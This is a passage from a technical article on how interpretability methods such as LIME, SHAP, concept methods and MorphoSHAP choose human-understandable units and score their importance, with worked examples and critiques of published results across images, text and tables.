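# How interpretability methods choose human-understandable units and score their importance

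## Units, scores and the three families of methods

Interpretability methods are techniques for explaining why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many of them list the things that contributed to a single output and give each one a number. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best known, LIME, with the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A *unit* is anything that receives a number in such a list, here a symptom, and the number is its *score*. Choosing the units and computing the scores are separate steps, and a mistake in either can make an explanation fail.

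The model is a function, f, that takes an input x, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row from a patient's record, and returns a number f(x), the output score. A model that chooses among several classes computes one score for each, and an explanation concerns one class at a time. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit as this score, which is the raw score of a class before the model converts its scores into probabilities. To explain why a language model continues a sentence with "are" and not "is", a researcher can use the difference between the logits of the two words. Sarpong and Commey reserve the word *attribution* for splitting one prediction into contributions, which excludes other forms of explanation such as similar past cases, rules, or statements of what would have changed the outcome.

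### Why the model's own numbers make poor units

The numbers a model runs on would be the simplest units to score, but individually they mean little to people. An image classifier runs on pixel values, and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) points out that nobody describes a picture by saying that its fifth pixel has a value of 28. A language model replaces each token (a word or a piece of one) with an embedding, a long list of numbers whose separate entries mean nothing to a reader. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines interpretation as mapping something abstract into a domain that a person can make sense of. Pictures and text qualify because people can look at them or read them, but abstract vector spaces, including those that contain embeddings, do not.

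Scoring whole tokens makes the list readable again, but a readable unit can still be ambiguous. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use the syllogism that Socrates is human and therefore mortal. If the token "Socrates" gets a high score, the model may have responded to it as a name, as a logical variable, as the subject of a premise, or just to its capital letter, and the score is the same in every case. Zhang and Wang conclude that distinct concepts need distinct units. Image patches meet that standard fairly well, since a patch showing a dog's ear has only a few related readings (its shape, colour or texture). Their objection to tokens matters most when the model is reasoning over a text, and less when a word has one main role, as "good" does in a film review.

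Neurons, the small computing elements inside a network, make poor units for a different reason. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them (*superposition*), and a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. This is the main argument for learning new units from a model's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce on a given input.

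That argument is now in dispute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of internal components that reproduce a behaviour while every other component stays at its average activation. For making a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, so the circuit was about as small as one built from learned features. This result came from two changes in method. Arora and colleagues read the neurons' activations inside each processing block instead of the block's output, which earlier work had used, and this alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also used a better way of scoring neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds on the finding and cites work on a larger Qwen model in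 which short descriptions of neurons predicted when they would activate strongly. Still, a person can't necessarily interpret a set of neurons just because it is small. Arora and colleagues give one example that bears on meaning, in which small groups of neurons carry out the step from a city to its state, but their main comparison measures how many neurons a circuit needs, not what each one represents.

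### Representation, mapping back and scoring

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, separates the features a model uses from the *interpretable representation* its explanation uses, and the two need not resemble each other. A text classifier can run on embeddings while its explanation uses a list of words, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. For images, the list contains patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) describes the representation as an interface between the machine's encoding and pieces of information that people can understand, with a transformation in each direction.

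The whole procedure then goes as follows. The *representation step* turns the input x into m units. A pattern z = (z₁, …, zₘ) of ones and zeros says which of them are present, and x itself corresponds to the pattern of all ones. The model cannot process such a pattern, so a second rule, the *mapping back*, turns it into an input of the ordinary kind. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this rule as hₓ. The subscript matters: the rule belongs to one particular input, which is how a few ones can stand for a whole photograph. If S is the set of units that z marks as present, running the model on the result gives the *value function*

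v(S) = f(hₓ(z)),

the model's output when only the units in S are there. Last comes the *scoring step*, which condenses the values of v into one number per unit, φ₁ to φₘ.

A small invented model makes this concrete. It rates the sentiment of film reviews, positive numbers meaning praise, and its input is the phrase "not good film". The units are the three words, and mapping back consists of deleting the absent ones. Let n equal 1 when "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and let g do the same for "good". The output is

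−n + 3g − 4ng.

"Film" does not appear in the formula, since it has no effect, so the eight possible patterns give only four different cases.

| Text the model receives | n | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not film | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| good film | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| not good film | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The numbers in the table are made up but plausible. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey, reports that negating words often turn positive words negative, at a lower intensity. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) lists a score of 0.556 for "good" and finds that most negators lower the scores of positive words by 0.8 to 1.0 points. That would put "not good" between −0.24 and −0.44, or 44 to 80 per cent as strong as "good", compared with two thirds as strong in the table.

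The table fully describes this model's response to these words, but it does not determine how important "good" was. Adding "good" raises the output when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present. Any single score for "good" has to combine these two effects, and methods differ in how they do it.

A representation also limits what an explanation can express, however careful the scoring. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can show it. Units that suit the problem can expose a model's flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, and the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of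 the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the "Atheism" class. Readers can see from these words that the classifier had picked up an accident of the data, which they could not have seen in a list of embedding coordinates.

### What each family chooses

*Attribution methods* usually take parts of the input as units and divide the model's output among them. Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive method actually divides the difference between f(x) and the output at a reference point, the baseline, even if the user didn't choose one deliberately. If the baseline in the running example is the phrase with all its words deleted, the output there is 0, and a method whose scores add up exactly to the difference must give "not", "good" and "film" scores that total −2. Methods split this total differently. Shapley values, for instance, average a unit's effect over all the orders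 in which the units could be added.

*Surrogate methods* fit a simple model to a complicated model's outputs and present the simple model's parameters as the explanation. LIME switches units off at random, maps each pattern back to an input, records f's output, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to patterns close to the original input. Anyone can measure a surrogate's errors by comparing its outputs with those of f. No formula of the form a + bn + cg reproduces all four rows of the table, because the last term of the true formula multiplies n by g. A small decision tree would reproduce them exactly, so the kind of surrogate the user chooses determines which errors are possible.

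*Concept methods* find their units in the model's internal activations. They split the model into two parts, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ computes the activations at some layer and f₂ computes the output from them. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that maps each input to a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between showing the degree to which it is present. In some methods, a person names the concept first. TCAV (Kim and colleagues, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017), for example, takes a user's examples of a concept, such as stripes, and looks for a matching direction in the activations. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, extract a set of concepts automatically, and people name them afterwards. To map back, some concept methods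 rebuild activations from concepts and pass them to f₂, so they don't need to create a new sentence or picture.

Concepts can also capture interactions between words that a list of individual words leaves out. Suppose the sentiment model had an internal concept of negated praise, p, equal to 1 only when "not" and "good" are both present. The output would then be the sum −n + 3g − 4p, in which p replaces the product of n and g as a unit with its own coefficient.

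The boundaries between the families are loose, and the names explain why. "Concept" says where the units come from, while "attribution" and "surrogate" say how the scores arise, so one method can fall under two names or all three. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, several methods that pass scores backwards through a network, and the Shapley methods all produce explanations of one form,

φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ,

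and that LIME's regression, with a particular weighting of the patterns, returns exactly the Shapley values. Surrogate and attribution are in that case two routes to the same numbers. On the concept side, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, split existing methods into extracting concepts and scoring them, and treat the scoring as ordinary attribution with concepts in place of pixels. Kůr and colleagues add a warning. Scores of this kind describe the model as rebuilt from its concepts, whose output may differ from the original's.

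Recent work deliberately combines the families. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) discovers concepts for each class of image, then maps where each one appears and how it contributes to the prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines two sets of scores for the same output, one over input tokens and one over concepts. Ameisen and colleagues combine all three families. They train a surrogate for part of a language model, build it from learned features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and compute linear attributions between those features. On prompts chosen to exclude the easy cases, the largest surrogate for their 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original half the time. To explain a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, though the two models may still reach that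 output in different ways. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea of a common toolkit to methods that score training examples and model components.

### One prediction or the whole model

The table for "not good film" is a *local* explanation because it covers only one phrase. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over all the inputs that matter. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both terms precisely for surrogates, where the explanation is a simple model that stays close to f. A local explanation does so within a distance r of one input, and a global explanation does so over the whole region of intended use.

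Global and local explanations can't replace each other. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the reverse. A formula that was accurate everywhere would also be accurate near each input, but for a complex model, nobody knows how to find such a formula that is also short enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar difficulty in language models. The connections that hold between features across all prompts were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt, because irrelevant connections interfere.

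A common compromise is to compute many local explanations and pool them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) rank genes by the average absolute value of their local scores. Such a ranking shows which units the model relies on but hides whether they raise or lower the output, which matters for a word like "good" that can raise it in one review and lower it in the next. *Regional Explanations* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, dividing the input space into cells and giving each input the importance scores of its cell. Early concept methods instead scored a concept for a whole class of images. Fel and colleagues then added scores for single images, which let them group pictures of espresso by what the classifier had relied on, such as the foam or the handle of the cup.

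### Importance to the model and importance in the world

All these scores describe the model f. They measure what affects its prediction, which a reader can easily mistake for what affects the real outcome.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, gives the standard cautionary example. In the 1990s a project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-based system learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. A negative score for asthma would correctly explain such a model, but using that score to decide whom to send home could kill people. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but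 the researchers did not use them on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns of this sort they contained.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) finds the same error in business research, where researchers move from claims about the predicted outcome to claims about the actual outcome, usually without noting the change. The sign of a score can also mislead. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a carbohydrate-rich breakfast gets a negative score in a prediction of diabetes because it explains a high glucose reading that would otherwise have pointed to the disease, not because it protects against diabetes.

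Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, put the causal question in a form that can be compared with a score. For a feature Xᵢ and a real outcome Y, they ask for

E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)],

the average change in Y if someone reached into the world and moved the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They then built small artificial worlds in which they knew the answer. In one of them X₁ affects X₂, which affects Y. A predictor that sees both features gets all it needs from X₂, so X₁ has a low importance score although changing it would change Y a great deal. In another the feature is a consequence of Y, and there the error runs the other way: a high score, and no effect on Y from changing it.

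The kind of importance someone needs depends on their goal. Chen and colleagues contrast a refused loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant has to deal with the bank's model, even if it is flawed, and needs to know what it responds to. The biologist is interested in which genes determine the response to a drug, not in the model itself. A score can suggest which genes to test next, but an experiment has to confirm that they affect the response.

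## Choosing units in images, text and tables

Words in text and columns in a table provide a first set of units. A photograph has no such divisions, so anyone scoring its parts has to decide where each part begins and ends. Most people leave that decision to an algorithm.

### Superpixels

LIME's patches of similar pixels are usually called *superpixels*. SLIC, one of the most widely used algorithms for finding them, treats each pixel as a point with three coordinates for colour and two for position. As *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it, SLIC spreads k centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre nearest to it in colour and position combined. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the assignment. Quickshift, another common choice with LIME, works in the same five dimensions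 but groups pixels around the places where they lie most densely, so the number of patches depends on the image. With both algorithms, the mapping back to an image paints over the absent patches, and choosing the fill colour is a separate problem.

Both algorithms rely on colour boundaries following the boundaries of meaningful things, which is reasonable for a photo of a dog on a lawn but much less so for a scanned invoice. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They changed the units while keeping LIME's other settings fixed. The alternatives included boxes drawn around each piece of text by text-recognition software and a plain grid of 16 rectangles.

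The comparison used four measures. *Consistency* is the correlation between the unit rankings from repeated runs that differ only in which units are randomly removed. R² measures how well LIME's linear formula fits the network's outputs. The *deletion* score is the area under the curve of the network's output as units are removed from the highest-scoring down. A low area is good, because removing the important units should make the output fall early. The *insertion* score starts from a fully masked image and restores units in the same order, so a high area is good.

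| Units | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, plus one unit for the rest of the page | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Text boxes beat both kinds of superpixel on every measure. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this largely to units that match the structure of a document, but two rows of the table complicate that explanation. The grid cuts through paragraphs and still gave the most consistent scores, so much of the gain in consistency probably comes from having few units. The last row uses the same text boxes as the third but adds one unit for everything outside them, and its insertion and deletion scores are far worse. Some of the text boxes'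 advantage on those two tests therefore seems to depend on not treating the blank paper as a unit. Sokol and Flach suggest merging background superpixels into one unit to make an image explanation easier to read, but the nearest equivalent did badly on these documents.

The case for text boxes is stronger when the network relies on a small part of the page. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code that reveals their class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers use it as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 images. When they used text boxes as units, the code scored highest in 15 of them. The SLIC superpixel explanations ranked the code among the top five units in only 5 of those 15 documents. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. Because the code is so small, SLIC tends to merge it with the paper around it, which dilutes its score.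 The 15 documents were selected using the text-box ranking, so the comparison leaves out any codes that SLIC found and the text boxes missed. Still, an auditor using superpixels would have overlooked the shortcut in most of these 15 documents.

For photographs, a newer option is to take the units from a network that has learned to outline objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses Segment Anything, which can outline a car and, separately, its doors and windscreen. The method drops regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, using the share of one region that lies inside another to decide which is part of which. It assigns pixels that belong to no region to the nearest one. LIME first scores the whole objects, and the user can then split the highest-scoring ones into their parts and score again. Knab and colleagues warn that an explanation people find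 intuitive may not reflect the classifier's logic. This applies particularly to their units, because Segment Anything outlines what people see as objects, regardless of what the classifier uses.

### Shapes with names

The fourteenth superpixel in one photograph doesn't correspond to the fourteenth in the next, so their scores can't meaningfully be averaged over a dataset. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) avoids this problem by using shapes as units and labelling each with a size and a geometric name.

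To find the shapes, the method marks every pixel in a greyscale image that is darker than a chosen brightness level. The marked pixels form connected blobs, and filling the holes in the blobs gives a set of shapes. The method repeats this at each remaining level, and does the same for the pixels at or above each level. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested, so they form a tree, known as the *Tree of Shapes*. A photograph of a clock might yield a large disc for the face and thin shapes inside it for the hands. To limit the number of units, the method discards any shape that overlaps the ones it has already accepted by more than half.

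Each remaining shape gets one of eight size labels, from less than 1 per cent of the image to half of it or more. Fixed rules can assign the geometric label. A shape is "elongated" if it is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide, and otherwise a "circle" if it is close enough to round. For any other shape, the method simplifies the outline and counts the corners. Three corners make a triangle, four a rectangle, and five or six a polygon. The remaining shapes are "complex". For their main experiments, Prabhakaran and colleagues instead assigned the geometric labels with a small neural network trained on artificial shapes. The scores are Shapley values, which they estimated from 1,024 patterns of present and absent shapes.

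A circle that covers 1 to 5 per cent of the image has the same description in every image, so its scores can be pooled across images. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide the scores in each image by the sum of their absolute values, so that no image dominates. For each combination of size and shape, they then average the positive and negative contributions separately over all images of a class. The result might show, for example, that a classifier recognises a class mainly by large elongated shapes.

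The usefulness of such a summary depends on how accurate the labels are. To check them, Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the method on about 500 photographs of traffic signs, whose shapes are standardised by law. It found and correctly named the sign's shape 74 per cent of the time with the neural network and 57 per cent with the fixed rules. Circles were the hardest, at 68 per cent even with the network. The published summaries of whole classes are also inconsistent. Rectangles were the leading shape in 46.2 per cent of street-sign predictions according to the paper's text, but in 10 per cent according to its table. The labels make it possible to compare images, but these findings need redoing.

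The evidence on single images is better. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on five datasets and averaged the results over three network designs. The table below compares MorphoSHAP with the same kind of Shapley scoring using 50 SLIC superpixels as units, and with the best result from the ten other methods tested.

| Dataset | Deletion: shapes | Deletion: superpixels | Deletion: best rival | Insertion: shapes | Insertion: superpixels | Insertion: best rival |
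|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.144 | 0.876 | 0.736 | 0.847 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.074 | 0.876 | 0.776 | 0.843 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.116 | 0.364 | 0.197 | 0.885 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| Waterbirds (birds) | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.280 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| TissueMNIST (tissue cells) | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.820 | 0.445 | 0.552 |

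MorphoSHAP came first in seven of the ten comparisons. It lost to SHAP-BPT on deletion for Galaxy10 and TissueMNIST and on insertion for Waterbirds. SHAP-BPT also scores a tree of image regions but doesn't name them. Of the two deletion losses, only the one on TissueMNIST was tiny.

The insertion results probably make the method look better than it is. Each step on its curves adds one shape, which can cover half the picture, whereas one of 50 superpixels covers about 2 per cent. A method with large units can restore most of an image in the first few steps, which raises the area under the curve even if its ranking is no better.

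A user study with 43 participants and 976 trials avoided this problem by controlling the area shown. In the first task, participants saw only the part of an image that one method had scored highest and picked the object from four options (or "not sure"). MorphoSHAP showed its top-scoring shape, and the other methods showed the same number of pixels. Participants were right 91.7 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7 per cent with MorphoSHAP, 85.6 per cent with SHAP-BPT and 81.6 per cent with PartitionSHAP, which divides the image into rectangles. Grad-CAM is an older method that draws a blurred heat map from one of the network's last layers and does not use units in the sense used here. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

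In the second task, participants saw the whole image, its correct label and all the heat maps, and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. They chose MorphoSHAP 60.1 per cent of the time, SHAP-BPT 24.6 per cent and Grad-CAM 15.2 per cent. This is good evidence that people like explanations made of whole shapes, but little evidence that the explanations are right, because participants could only judge whether the highlighted area matched the object. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a correct heat map would highlight the water and look wrong to participants.

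### Subwords, words and phrases

Before an explanation begins, a language model's tokeniser has already divided the input. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer strings into *subwords*, so a blood pressure of "68/40" may become several pieces. An explanation can use different units, such as words, word stems, phrases, sentences or even groups of non-adjacent words, or it can keep the subwords. The mapping back can delete the absent units, as in the running example, because most text models accept inputs of any length.

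Words are easier for people to understand than subwords, but subwords are closer to what the model processes. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested whether using words loses anything. The models studied return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers in a single step, without writing any text. Delaunay explained 100 of the smallest model's decisions twice, once with words as units and once with the subwords of the model's own tokeniser. The inputs were invented notes about emergency patients and pairs of sentences, where the model had to determine whether one sentence followed from the other.

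One of the tests removed the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the units and averaged the fall in the probability of the model's answer. Delaunay's own method, S1-SHAP, computes Shapley values on the log-odds of the answer. On the three-way question about sentence pairs, removing its top units lowered the probability by 0.664 with words and 0.666 with subwords, while removing units at random lowered it by only about 0.2. Delaunay reports that word and subword results were within 0.03 of each other for all the methods, though a few differ by up to 0.037 on the companion test, which keeps only the top units. For short English texts and a small model, whole words seem to be as faithful as subwords, and they are easier to read.

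Grouping words into a larger unit can let a linear formula account for how they interact. In the running example, suppose "not good" is one unit and "film" is the other. The model's output is −2 whenever "not good" is present and 0 otherwise, which a linear formula reproduces exactly. This grouping avoids the problem of scoring a word that raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, but it also loses the information that "good" by itself raises the output.

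*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group parts of a text themselves. They start from words, sentences or paragraphs, then select phrases to separate or combine. Groups can't overlap. For each pattern of present and absent groups, the tool queries a language model ten times and measures the share of answers that meet a condition, such as containing the word "no". It uses these shares to estimate a Shapley value for each group.

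In Boyle and colleagues' worked example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, and the customer doesn't want to eat raw meat. The model correctly says no. With sentences as units, the two highest scores went to the sentences containing these facts, but each sentence also contained other things. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", which also received high scores, and the explanation's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues compute this score from deletion and insertion curves. They measure progress along the curves by the share of words removed or restored so that large groups gain no advantage, a correction that the MorphoSHAP curves lack.

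Boyle and colleagues also ran a two-stage study in which ten people, six with experience in machine learning, first created explanations for five kinds of task. Four experts then compared some of these explanations with those of two automatic methods, and chose the human-made one as most helpful 64 per cent of the time. They chose the explanation from MExGen, which starts with large units and splits only the highest-scoring ones, 28 per cent of the time, and the one from PartitionSHAP 8 per cent. The human-made explanations did best, at 75 per cent, on questions that require combining several facts, where the relevant clauses are scattered through the text. They did worst on prompts containing errors, where they tied with PartitionSHAP at 50 per cent.

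These results come from only four judges and ten sets of explanations. The people who formed the groups could also see the model's answers, so they may have chosen units that fitted the reasoning they expected. CafGa displays the fidelity curves partly to guard against this. Boyle and colleagues admit that the check is somewhat circular, because the scores and the curves both come from removing pieces of text.

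### Bins and binary codes for tables

The columns of a table, such as age or blood pressure, often already mean something to people, and Sokol and Flach point out that such data may not need an interpretable representation. But some explanations require units that can be absent, which is a problem for a column like age because every patient has one.

One solution is to count a value as present only if it exactly matches the value in the row being explained. This works for categories such as blood group. It is clumsy for numbers, because if a product has 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, then 69 grams counts as absent, and so does 0. The usual solution is to divide the range into bins first. Sokol and Flach give the example of a feature with the value 70 and three bins: below 40, from 40 up to 80, and 80 or more. The value 70 falls in the middle bin, so any other row gets a 1 for this feature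 if its value is also in that bin, and a 0 otherwise.

Suppose the feature is sugar content and the model is as simple as possible: it outputs 1 for products with at least 60 grams and 0 for the rest. (The model is invented, the bins are Sokol and Flach's.)

| Sugar, grams per 100 g | Bin | Code | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 40 to 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 70 | 40 to 80 | 1 | 1 |
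| 95 | 80 or more | 0 | 1 |

Binning and coding each lose information. Binning erases the difference between 45 and 70, although the model treats them differently. Coding then merges the two outer bins into "absent", which erases the difference between 10 and 95. The loss from coding grows quickly with the number of features and bins. Ten features with four bins each divide the data into 4¹⁰ boxes, more than a million, but the binary code can distinguish only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only the two bin edges around the explained value affect the code, and Sokol and Flach conclude that using more than three bins per feature does not necessarily help.

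The same losses make the mapping back random. A 0 could mean either outer bin, so the procedure picks one at random and then draws a number from it, for example from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that bin. A 1 identifies the bin, but the procedure still has to draw the number, so even a pattern of all ones doesn't recover the original row. Images and text avoid this because the mapping back can store the original pixels or words.

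In the sugar model, if the draws are spread evenly within the middle bin, half of them lie above 60 and the average output is ½. If the two outer bins are equally likely, the average output when the unit is absent is also ½. The unit therefore appears to have no effect, although sugar is the only input the model uses.

Sokol and Flach suggest reversing the order by drawing complete rows of ordinary numbers, running the model on them, and then converting them to binary codes. Each code stays attached to its original row, so nothing has to be mapped back, which removes a source of randomness. The two losses of information remain, and the person making the explanation must now choose rows close enough to the one being explained, which the binary patterns previously handled.

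Better bins reduce the losses. By default, LIME cuts each column at its quartiles, so each bin holds a quarter of the rows, without using the model's output. A decision tree places its cuts to separate different outcomes, and each leaf, or final branch, is a box in feature space. In the sugar example, a tree would cut at 60.

Sokol and Flach compared quartile bins and trees on four datasets: two with classes to predict (types of wine, and breast tumours) and two with numbers (Boston house prices, and the progression of diabetes). They measured how uniform the outcomes were within each box. For classes they used the Gini impurity,

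L(H) = Σ p(1 − p),

where p is the share of rows in box H that belong to a given class and the sum runs over all the classes. A box of ten rows with eight in one class and two in another has an impurity of 0.32, and a box with only one class has 0. For numbers they used the mean squared distance from the box's average. They averaged over the boxes, weighting each by its number of rows. Each method came in a global version, with one set of cuts for the whole dataset, and a local version, with separate cuts for the neighbourhood of every row.

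Trees produced purer boxes than the quartile codes on all four datasets and needed far fewer of them, especially in the local version. On the two numerical datasets, trees had to be larger to beat the quartile bins before the merging step, when the bins still have all their detail. A global tree needed 80 leaves to beat 441 quartile boxes for house prices, and 224 leaves to beat 428 boxes for diabetes.

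Sokol and Flach had no black-box model to explain, so they used the true outcomes in place of a model's predictions. They argue that this makes no difference, which is fair for comparing binning methods, since a tree can fit predictions just as it fits outcomes. A more serious limit is that they scored the global trees on the same rows the trees had learned from. Trees are built to minimise impurity or squared error, while quartile bins never use the outcomes, so trees were guaranteed some advantage, and its size on new rows is unknown. Trees also give a different kind of explanation, because a leaf usually combines conditions on several features, such as high sugar and low fibre, and so doesn't provide a separate unit for each column.

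### Weighing one set of units against another

Whether a unit is meaningful depends on who reads the explanation. For example, a shopper thinks of "high sugar content", while a food chemist may want the grams. Letting readers choose their own units could address this, but it takes considerable effort. In the CafGa study, novices rated the tool 3.0 for ease of use on a scale from 1 to 7, while people with machine-learning experience rated it 5.0. The novices nevertheless rated it higher for helping them understand the model, at 6.3 against 5.8. With four novices and six experienced users, this is only a hint that the people who find choosing units hardest may also benefit from it.

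Units also have to match what the model responds to, and readable units may not. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes may work less well for a classifier that relies on fine textures, such as fur. The best way to handle a suspected shortcut is to make it a unit of its own, as the text boxes did for the identification codes. For shortcuts nobody has thought of, a reasonable precaution is to compare explanations built from two quite different sets of units.

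Scores are harder to estimate when there are more units. Sixteen units can be present or absent in 65,536 combinations, and 50 units in about 10¹⁵, but a method like LIME tries a few thousand at most. Telnoff and colleagues saw this effect when they divided pages into text boxes and a grid over the remaining area. As the grid went from 4 × 4 to 30 × 10, consistency fell from 0.843 to 0.615, well below that of SLIC superpixels. With too few units, a single unit can mix relevant and irrelevant facts, as the sentences in the restaurant example did. Boyle and colleagues leave open the question of how to help users balance these two problems.

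When units overlap, one can get credit for another's effect. Suppose MorphoSHAP finds a circle inside a rectangle, and the classifier responds only to the circle. MorphoSHAP shows every pixel that belongs to at least one present shape, so the circle is visible whenever the rectangle is present. Whichever shape is added first produces the whole effect, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each shape half the credit, so the rectangle looks important even though the classifier doesn't use it. CafGa and the method of Knab and colleagues don't allow their final units to overlap.

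Units need to be comparable only when someone wants to pool or compare explanations, and comparable units may match the model less closely. If every row of a table uses the same bins, "40 to 80 grams of sugar" means the same thing in each row. Sokol and Flach recommend fitting new bins around each explained row because they follow the model's behaviour there more closely, but the bin edges then differ from row to row. A bank explaining one refused loan can use these local bins, but an auditor comparing a thousand refusals needs shared ones.

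## Deciding what it means for a unit to be absent

Most methods score a unit by comparing the model's output with and without it, but few models accept an input with a unit missing. A risk formula that multiplies a patient's age by a coefficient gives no result if the age is blank. A convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, slides small filters across a full rectangle of pixels, so its input can't have a hole in it. Whoever explains the model has to fill the gap with something, and the scores depend on what they choose.

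The main exception is text, where the mapping back can simply delete words, though the result may be odd. For example, deleting "good" from "not good film" leaves "not film", which few reviewers would write.

### What a removal method has to specify

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods work by simulating the removal of features, and that three choices define each method. The first is how to remove a feature. The second is which model behaviour to measure. Most methods measure the output, but some measure the prediction's error, which shows whether a feature made the prediction more accurate rather than just higher. The third is how to summarise the results across the different sets of remaining features.

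| Method | Removal | Behaviour observed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set the unit to zero | One prediction | Effect of removing the unit alone |
| LIME for images | Replace it with a colour | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear formula |
| KernelSHAP | Draw values from the data | One prediction | Shapley values |
| Permutation test | Draw values from the data | Error over a whole dataset | Effect of removing the unit alone |

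The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Changing only the summary can reverse the sign of a score. In the running example, removing one word at a time from the full phrase gives "good" a score of −1, while adding one word at a time to an empty phrase gives it 3.

Covert and colleagues consider a removal genuine only if the result does not depend on the removed value. Blurring part of an image fails this condition because a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible. LIME's procedure for tables also fails because it always draws the replacement from a different bin than the original value's. LIME's default for images has the same defect, although Covert and colleagues list it among the methods that use fixed values. It fills each hidden superpixel with the average colour of its own pixels, which preserves some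 of the information it should remove.

Another approach is to train a separate model on each possible subset of the units, so that absent units don't need filled-in values. With 20 units, this requires about a million models, and the scores describe all of those models together instead of the one that needed explaining.

### Three value functions

As before, let S be the set of present units. Let A be the set of absent units and x_S the values of the present units in the input being explained. The three most common ways to fill in the absent units each give a different value function.

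With a *fixed baseline*, the absent units take their values from one reference input r, such as a black image or a row of column averages:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_A).

The *marginal* version draws the absent values from random rows of the data, ignoring the values of the present units, and averages the outputs:

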